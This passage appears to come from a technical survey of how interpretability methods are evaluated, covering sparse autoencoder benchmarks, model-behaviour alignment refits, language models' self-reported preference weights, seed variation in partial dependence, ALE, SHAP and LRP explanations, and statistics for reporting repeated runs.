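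Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs. The Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct each activation from nested subsets of its latents, recovered the planted directions best but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed well by exploiting the overlaps between directions, without learning the directions.

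*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran four designs on the same benchmark with its own training settings. One SAE with 20 active latents explained 89.7% of the variance in the activations and had an average best cosine of 0.644. Another design with 100 active latents explained almost as much, 89.1%, but its average best cosine was only 0.489. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest cosines of the four, 0.309 and 0.375, so the ranking of designs differed from the first study's. Both studies still found that good reconstruction is weak evidence of recovery.

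### Checking the common scores against the planted truth

Other common scores for SAEs test whether the latents are useful for some task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three of these scores on synthetic data. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the planted directions, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and computed the rank correlation between each score and MCC. Ignoring scale is reasonable here because an accuracy and an average cosine have no common unit, and people use these scores mainly to rank SAEs.

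Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one concept and checks whether the classifier for that concept loses more accuracy than those for related concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the latents for the irrelevant concept, in this case gender.

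| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on directions the SAEs should not have learned | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing row is for concepts that combine two or three planted directions, and this score matched the ground truth fairly well. At its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP had no relation to MCC. TPP also followed MCC more closely on rare directions, which an SAE with 4,096 latents has no room for, than on the common directions the SAE should have learned. Chanin included the rare directions as a negative control, so a high correlation there suggests that TPP measures something other than recovery.

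With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. At the usual setting, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65, but a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the planted directions, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On modified versions of the synthetic data, the correlation at that setting ranged from 0.90 down to −0.10. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR. Results on a real language model support this advice, since with 500 latents both scores fell as the SAEs trained.

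A score can have a good rank correlation with MCC even if it barely differs between SAEs. When the classifier could use 16 latents to detect a single planted direction, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Compressing the differences into such a narrow range doesn't change the ranks, but it makes the differences hard to measure on real data, where small random errors can reverse the order.

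### When a refit lets the wrong model win

Cognitive scientists compare neural networks with people by measuring how well a network's internal representation predicts human judgments. They often refit the representation first with a linear transformation, which can stretch, rotate and mix its dimensions. Like the refitted R², the resulting score is unaffected by all such differences. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody expects a network's units to correspond one to one with anything in the brain. But the refit can also remove the differences that would distinguish one network from another.

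Suppose one network represents each image by two numbers, (a, b), and another represents it by (a, 10b). Images that differ in b are much further apart in the second network, so the two networks disagree about which images are similar. If the researcher is free to rescale each dimension, both networks can produce exactly the same judgments, and no amount of data will show which one is closer to people.

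In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how serious this is in practice. They used 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three images was the odd one out. They refitted each network to these judgments and adjusted its randomness to match how inconsistent people are. Then they generated artificial judgments from one network at a time, refitted all 20 to those judgments from scratch, and checked whether the network that had generated the data predicted new judgments best.

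With a few thousand training judgments, the network that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 judgments and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. In particular, a version of OpenAI's CLIP often ranked first on data that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

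The networks whose representations changed most in the refit were the hardest to identify as the source of the data. When Avitan and Golan used less flexible refits, identification improved but predictions of the human judgments got worse. A researcher who chose the refit by prediction accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that makes the networks hardest to tell apart.

The percentages depend on the set of networks, and they fell to about 70% when Avitan and Golan added ten more. The test was also easier in one respect than a comparison with human data, because the true source was always one of the candidates. Human data come from a person's brain, which is not among the candidates.

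### Weights that a language model reports about itself

Researchers can also ask a language model to explain its own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations against a known answer. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each character always chooses the option with the higher weighted total. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

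The researchers then had the models make a new set of choices and used these to estimate how heavily each model weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights on a scale from −100 to 100. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a baseline, they asked the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the same questions, and the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Because the weights were random, the models could not have achieved the higher correlations by guessing what people usually like.

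Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not among the examples. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the models had not learned in the experiment, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Ignoring scale is justified in this test because the training choices contain no information about the overall size of a character's weights. If all five weights double, both options' totals double and the choice stays the same. Order and sign, however, are fixed, since each weight is labeled with its attribute and a minus sign means that the character dislikes the attribute. Scoring therefore needs no search for the best match and no absolute value, so chance correlations average out to zero instead of producing a positive noise floor.

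Pearson correlation also ignores a constant added to every weight, even though the choices do determine that constant. Suppose the true weights are 60, 20, 10, −20 and −40, and the model reports 100, 60, 50, 20 and 0. Every reported weight is 40 too high, so the correlation is 1. But the character avoids the fourth attribute, and the positive weight reported for it implies that the character seeks it out. The cosine between the two lists is 0.73. It ignores only their overall size, so by the principle at the start of this section it is the better score here.

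Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the test on open models from the Qwen3 family. They rescaled the weights in use so that the largest had a magnitude of 100, and averaged the correlations over the characters. Their largest model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Partway through training, its weights in use correlated at 0.82 with the target weights but only about 0.25 with its own reports. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports.

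Two smaller models chose about as well as the others, but the correlation between their reports and the weights they used was clearly negative. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain this. A score that takes absolute values, as MCC does, would have counted these reports as partly accurate.

Even an accurate report does not show that a model examined its own decision process. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training could have given the models stored facts about their preferences, which they then retrieved, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility. A correlation between two lists of weights cannot distinguish retrieving such facts from examining the decision process.

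Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-on networks, each pair on one new character, so that both members chose well but only one reported accurately. For each add-on, they measured how much each part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting, then computed the cosine between the two patterns. The cosine averaged 0.34 for the add-ons that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same parts of the network as choices do, but the two groups' cosines overlapped too much to show reliably whether a single add-on reported accurately.

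## What variation across random seeds shows

A recovery score from a single run may partly reflect luck, because the data, the model's training and sometimes the explanation method involve random choices. Researchers therefore repeat the test with different seeds and report how much the results vary.

### What a seed may change

A seed can determine the input values, the noise in the outcomes, a network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and which units dropout switches off. Many explanation methods also use random sampling, for example to choose the cases from which they compute an attribution, and the scoring may use randomly chosen examples too. Results reported over "15 seeds" could therefore reflect variation in any or all of these.

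The linear regression from the earlier sections misses the parabola in y = 2x₁ + x₂² + noise, and with unlimited data its slope for x₂ would be zero. With 1,000 rows and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the slope varies as follows.

| What changes between runs | Standard deviation of the slope for x₂ |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and training order | 0 |
| Noise | 0.005 |
| Noise and inputs | 0.021 |

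The first figure is zero because a linear regression has only one best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. The second is 0.1/√(1,000/3). Redrawing the inputs as well makes the spread about four times as large, because the slope of the line then also depends on which parts of the parabola the sample covers. A paper could describe any of these experiments as "15 seeds". In every run of all three experiments, the curve for x₂ would be an almost flat line, with an MSE of about 0.089 against the parabola.

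### Splitting the error of a curve

Heiß and colleagues worked out how much of a curve's error repeated runs can reveal. For partial dependence and ALE, the squared error at one input value, averaged over runs, is

MSE = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

| Component | Source |
|---|---|
| Model bias | The fitted models differ from the generating function in the same way on average |
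| Estimation bias | Curves computed from a finite sample differ on average from the fitted model's exact curve |
| Model variance | Different training runs produce different models |
| Estimation variance | Different samples give different curves for the same model |

Partial dependence has no estimation bias if the researcher computes the curve on data that the model did not train on. ALE can have estimation bias even then, because some of its intervals may contain no cases.

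Estimation variance is easy to calculate for partial dependence. Suppose the fitted model is x₁ + x₁x₂, and x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1. At x₁ = 2, the ICE curves have heights of 2 + 2x₂, with a variance of 4. The partial dependence estimate is the average of these heights, so with 250 cases it has a variance of 4/250 = 0.016, or a standard deviation of 0.13. Without the interaction, all the centred ICE curves would be identical and the estimation variance would be zero. ALE is more sensitive to sample size because it averages within intervals, and dividing 250 cases into 50 intervals leaves only about five in each.

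Heiß and colleagues measured these components on three functions: a short formula with correlated inputs, the Friedman function, and a physics formula for interfering waves. They fitted XGBoost and an additive model with pairwise interactions to samples of 1,250 and 10,000 rows, using a well-tuned and a deliberately overfit version of each. For each combination, they drew new data, refitted the model and recomputed the curves 30 times. To separate the two kinds of variance, they also held fitted models fixed and computed each model's curves on 30 new datasets.

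### Thirty curves that are wrong together

The formula with correlated inputs is x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Averaging over x₂ gives x₁ + 1/2, so the correct partial dependence curve for x₁ is a straight line of slope 1.

Heiß and colleagues trained the tuned XGBoost model on 1,000 of 1,250 rows and computed the curve on the other 250. Over 30 runs, the MSE was 0.301, the bias 0.54 and the variance 0.012. The squared bias, 0.289, accounts for 96% of the MSE. A typical run differed from the average curve by √0.012 = 0.11, but the average curve differed from the correct line by about five times as much. Someone who plotted all 30 curves would see a narrow band and might take it as a sign of accuracy.

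The probable cause is that partial dependence uses combinations of inputs that are absent from the training data, such as x₁ = 2 with x₂ near −1. When x₁ is 2, x₂ averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The model seems to extrapolate to these combinations in much the same way each time. ALE, which avoids them, had an MSE of 0.047 against its own correct curve in the same setting. Partial dependence also had a low MSE, 0.009, with the tuned additive model, so the large error came from using it with XGBoost on these inputs.

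| XGBoost model, partial dependence of x₁ | Bias | Variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, 1,250 rows | 0.54 | 0.012 | 0.301 |
| Overfitted, 1,250 rows | 0.32 | 0.086 | 0.188 |
| Tuned, 10,000 rows | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.180 |
| Overfitted, 10,000 rows | 0.27 | 0.032 | 0.103 |

With eight times as much data, the tuned model's variance fell by two thirds, but its bias fell by only about a fifth. At both sample sizes, the overfitted model's curves varied more but had less error. For x₂ with 1,250 rows, however, the overfitted model had the larger error, with an MSE of 0.389 compared with 0.167 for the tuned model. Agreement between runs therefore did not show which model's curve was more accurate.

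Seeds that change only the model don't capture estimation variance, which comes from the choice of rows used to compute a curve. On the Friedman function, with an overfitted XGBoost model and curves computed on 250 rows, the partial dependence curve of one input had a variance of 0.112, of which 0.015 was estimation variance. For ALE, the variance was 4.66, of which 3.14 was estimation variance, so a study that retrained the model but always computed ALE on the same rows would have missed two thirds of the variation.

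(Even 30 repetitions do not measure these components exactly. Some of the ALE results had more estimation variance than total variance, which is impossible for the true values. Heiß and colleagues suspect that the intervals were unstable.)

### Model seeds and explainer seeds

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation for Shapley values on real data. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of methods, fills in inputs it treats as unknown from a background sample, here 100 training rows. Hwang and colleagues first changed the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then changed the background sample's seed with the model fixed, using five seeds each time. The study measures agreement, not accuracy, because no true attributions were available.

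The training seed generally made more difference than the background seed on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, but less on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. More data make the trained models more alike, but the background sample still has only 100 rows.

The disagreements often changed the main message of an explanation. On one of the large datasets, about credit risk, Hwang and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions several times without retraining it. For the same customer, the most important input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. But the distance between the two lists of attributions almost never exceeded the threshold the researchers had set using random attributions. Both results are possible because a change of only 0.002 can reverse the order of two inputs with attributions of 0.051 and 0.050.

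When there are many inputs, one version of SHAP evaluates only a random selection of input combinations, and the explainer's seed did not control that selection. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not attribute all of the explainer's variation to the background sample.

Replacing the random background with 100 cluster centres that summarise the training data greatly reduced the variation in attributions between runs, but it also moved them away from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. The cluster centres define a slightly different target quantity, so this isn't necessarily a calculation error. But a user who wanted attributions relative to the full training data would get stable values for that other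 quantity instead.

### Two hundred fine-tuned models

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, removed the explainer's randomness by using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that always gives the same result for the same model and text. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model. The seed controlled the order of the training examples, dropout, and the initial weights of the final classification layer, while the data and the pretrained weights stayed the same.

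In one test, models had to classify ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". Loncour and colleagues selected 100 models with perfect accuracy, and texts on which all the models agreed. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average of the other models' explanations. The mean correlation was close to 1, and the explanations gave high relevance only to the name, which is correct.

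They next replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the class. For sentences without "John", the score fell to about 0.7. Explanations made of random numbers would score about 0, so the models' explanations still agreed to some extent, even though no word in these sentences identifies the class. On average, relevance was highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. LRP can assign relevance only to words that are present, so it cannot show that the decision depends on a missing word. The agreement may partly reflect tendencies that the models share because they started from the same pretrained weights.

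Comparing each explanation with an average also makes agreement look higher than it is between two models. If every pair of explanations has a correlation of ρ, the correlation of one with the average of many others is about √ρ, because averaging cancels out the others' individual deviations. A score of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' explanations.

### Identical explanations with different scores

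The scoring procedure can vary more than the explanations do. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) studied verbal descriptions of the latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One language model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description. Another uses the description to predict the latent's activations, and one common score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each latent, each time drawing ten texts from the 100 that activated it most.

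For one latent in a small language model, three of the five descriptions were identical: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Their scores were 0.729, 0.251 and −0.008. The other two descriptions were very similar and scored 0.498 and −0.177. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the differences to the texts used for scoring. In a separate test, they kept the texts fixed and reworded the descriptions. The score was much more stable, which supports their explanation.

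The averages over all latents reveal a further problem.

| Average correlation | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 239 latents | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B, 159 latents | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If chance differences between draws affected each latent independently, they would almost cancel out in these averages. Within a draw, the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an average over 239 of them should vary by only about 0.3/√239 = 0.02. The averages actually have a range of more than 0.6, and the pattern is almost the same for both language models. Something in each draw must have shifted most of the scores together, perhaps a seed that ordered or selected the texts in the same way for every latent. The study therefore has closer to five independent observations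 of the draw's effect than to 1,195 (five draws times 239 latents).

A shift common to all latents cannot fully explain the differences between draws, because it would leave the ranking of the latents unchanged. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another only about as much as expected by chance. For this score, the draw accounted for about half of the variance and the SAE design for only a few percent. A comparison of two SAE designs on one draw could therefore easily be reversed on another.

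### What 15 runs can show

Authors often write "0.968 ± 0.003" without saying whether the second number is a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, describes the uncertainty of their average. More runs reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation, so an author can make results look more stable by reporting the standard error.

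For 15 runs, a 95% interval for the average is the mean plus or minus 2.14 × SD/√15, where SD is the standard deviation. The 2.14 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the SD being an estimate. One new run will probably fall within a wider range, the mean plus or minus 2.14 × SD × √(1 + 1/15).

| Number of runs | Interval for the average | Range for one new run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 SD | ± 4.97 SD |
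| 5 | ± 1.24 SD | ± 3.04 SD |
| 15 | ± 0.55 SD | ± 2.21 SD |
| 30 | ± 0.37 SD | ± 2.08 SD |

In the time-series study, the standard deviations were 0.002 to 0.003. For an average of 0.968 and a standard deviation of 0.003, the interval for the average is 0.966 to 0.970, and the range for a new run is 0.961 to 0.975. The range for a new run is more relevant to someone who will apply the method once, to one dataset.

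Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed. Hwang and colleagues compared every pair of their five runs, but they point out that the ten comparisons are not independent because each run appears in four of them. Treating them as ten independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

An interval also doesn't measure errors that all the runs share. At a typical point on the XGBoost curve, the standard error over 30 runs is 0.11/√30 = 0.02, so the interval extends 0.04 on either side of the average curve, but the correct line is 0.54 away. More runs would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

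When comparing two methods, researchers should apply both to the same datasets and fitted models. Here are five invented MSEs for each method:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.160 |
| Method B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.184 |
| B minus A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.024 |

Some datasets are much harder than others, so each method's scores vary widely. If the researcher ignores the fact that both methods ran on the same five datasets, the standard error of the difference is 0.038, and the result looks like chance. The five paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.0055 and a standard error of 0.0024. Their 95% interval is 0.017 to 0.031, so A is reliably better on data of this kind. Using the same seed number does not always create such pairs, because if one method draws random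 numbers before the program generates the data, the two methods will receive different datasets.

Researchers should also report the worst run, because an average can hide an occasional failure. If a method fails in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 15 runs is 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The worst score also tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, so two methods' worst runs are comparable only if both methods had the same number of runs.

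### Averaging correlations close to 1

Differences between correlations near 1 look smaller than they are. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, but the share of variance that the estimate fails to explain, 1 − r², falls from 2% to 0.2%. Reporting 1 − r² makes this tenfold difference visible, but has little effect on which method has the better average, because 1 − r² is almost exactly 2(1 − r) when r is near 1.

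Correlations near 1 also have a lopsided distribution, since they can fall a long way but cannot rise above 1. With an average of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01, two standard deviations above the average would be 1.01, which is impossible. Fisher's z transformation corrects this by stretching the scale near 1:

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

where log is the natural logarithm. The researcher converts each correlation to z, calculates the average and the interval, and converts the results back. The upper limit then always stays below 1.

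Fisher's z transformation gives more weight to the best runs. If two runs score 0.999 and 0.90, their ordinary average is 0.950. Their z values are 3.80 and 1.47, which average to 2.64, and this converts back to a score of 0.990. The averages of r and of 1 − r² reflect the bad run more strongly, so Fisher's z is better suited to intervals and comparisons than to claims about reliability. Researchers should make the individual scores available whichever average they choose.

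The usual formula for the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points in the correlation. It does not apply to response curves, because neighbouring points on a smooth curve are not independent. Sampling the same curve at 8,100 points instead of 81 would make the calculated standard error about ten times smaller without adding any information. Researchers should instead estimate the standard error from the variation between runs.

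### Averaging scores and averaging curves

A researcher can score each run's curve and average the scores, or average the curves first and score the result. For MSE, the difference between the two is the variation of the curves around their average:

average MSE = MSE of the average curve + variance between runs

For the tuned XGBoost model, the average MSE was 0.301, and the average of the 30 curves had an MSE of 0.289. For the overfitted model on the same number of rows, the figures were 0.188 and 0.105.

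Correlations can differ even more. Suppose the true curve is x² on an even grid from −1 to 1, and two runs return x² + x and x² − x. Each run has a correlation of 0.46 with the truth, but their average is x², which has a correlation of 1. A paper that scored only the average would report perfect recovery, even though a single run would give a badly tilted parabola.

Averaging can also produce a shape that appears in none of the runs. If the threshold is at 0.4 in half the runs and at 0.8 in the other half, the average curve has two smaller steps with a flat section between them.

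Scoring the average is appropriate if users will also average several curves. Heiß and colleagues tested one way to do this, cross-validation, which trains five models on different parts of the data and averages their curves. For the overfitted XGBoost model with 1,250 rows, it cut the variance of the curve for x₂ from 0.242 to 0.129. It reduced the MSE of the tuned model's curve for x₁, where almost all the error was bias, only from 0.301 to 0.295.

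### When the runs disagree

If explanations differ across seeds, the method may be unreliable, or it may be correctly describing different models. For example, if the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, one training run might produce 2x₁ and another 2x₂. Both models predict almost equally well, but the correct partial dependence curve for x₁ has a slope of 2 in the first model and 0 in the second. A method that returned the same curve for both would be wrong about at least one of them. The average of the two correct curves has a slope of 1, which matches the generating function but neither model.

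Researchers can often tell which explanation applies. If they run the method repeatedly on the generating function, or on one fixed model, any variation must come from the method and the data it samples. If the results vary only when the model changes, they should then compare the models' predictions. The comparison must include the artificial input combinations that the method uses, because models that agree on ordinary data may disagree on those.

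Agreement across training seeds also needs scrutiny, because a method may give stable results only because it is insensitive to what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, so they could look very stable across seeds for this reason.

Comparing predictions is not enough for methods that read a network's internal values. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examines a popular method of this kind for vision transformers, which are networks that divide an image into patches. The method applies the network's final classification step to each patch separately and maps the scores for a class such as "elephant". Users expect the elephant to score higher than the background. Schaffer and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic images of an object placed in random noise. With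 the same data distribution and network design, some training seeds produced maps that highlighted the object, and others produced maps that highlighted the background.

They also proved that a simple transformer can give exactly the same outputs with either kind of map. In a simplified version, the object's patch carries a signal of 3 and a background patch a signal of 1. The network multiplies the signals by a number α when it collects them for the final decision, and the classification step divides by α, so α has no effect on the prediction. But the mapping method applies the classification step to the patches without the multiplication. The object's score minus the background's is then (3 − 1)/α, which is 1 if α = 2 and −1 if α = −2.

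Partial dependence, ALE and Shapley values depend only on a model's predictions, so apart from sampling error they would be identical for these two networks. The maps reflect a real difference in the weights, but a user who took the inverted map to mean that the network relies on the background would be mistaken, because both networks produce the same output for every image.
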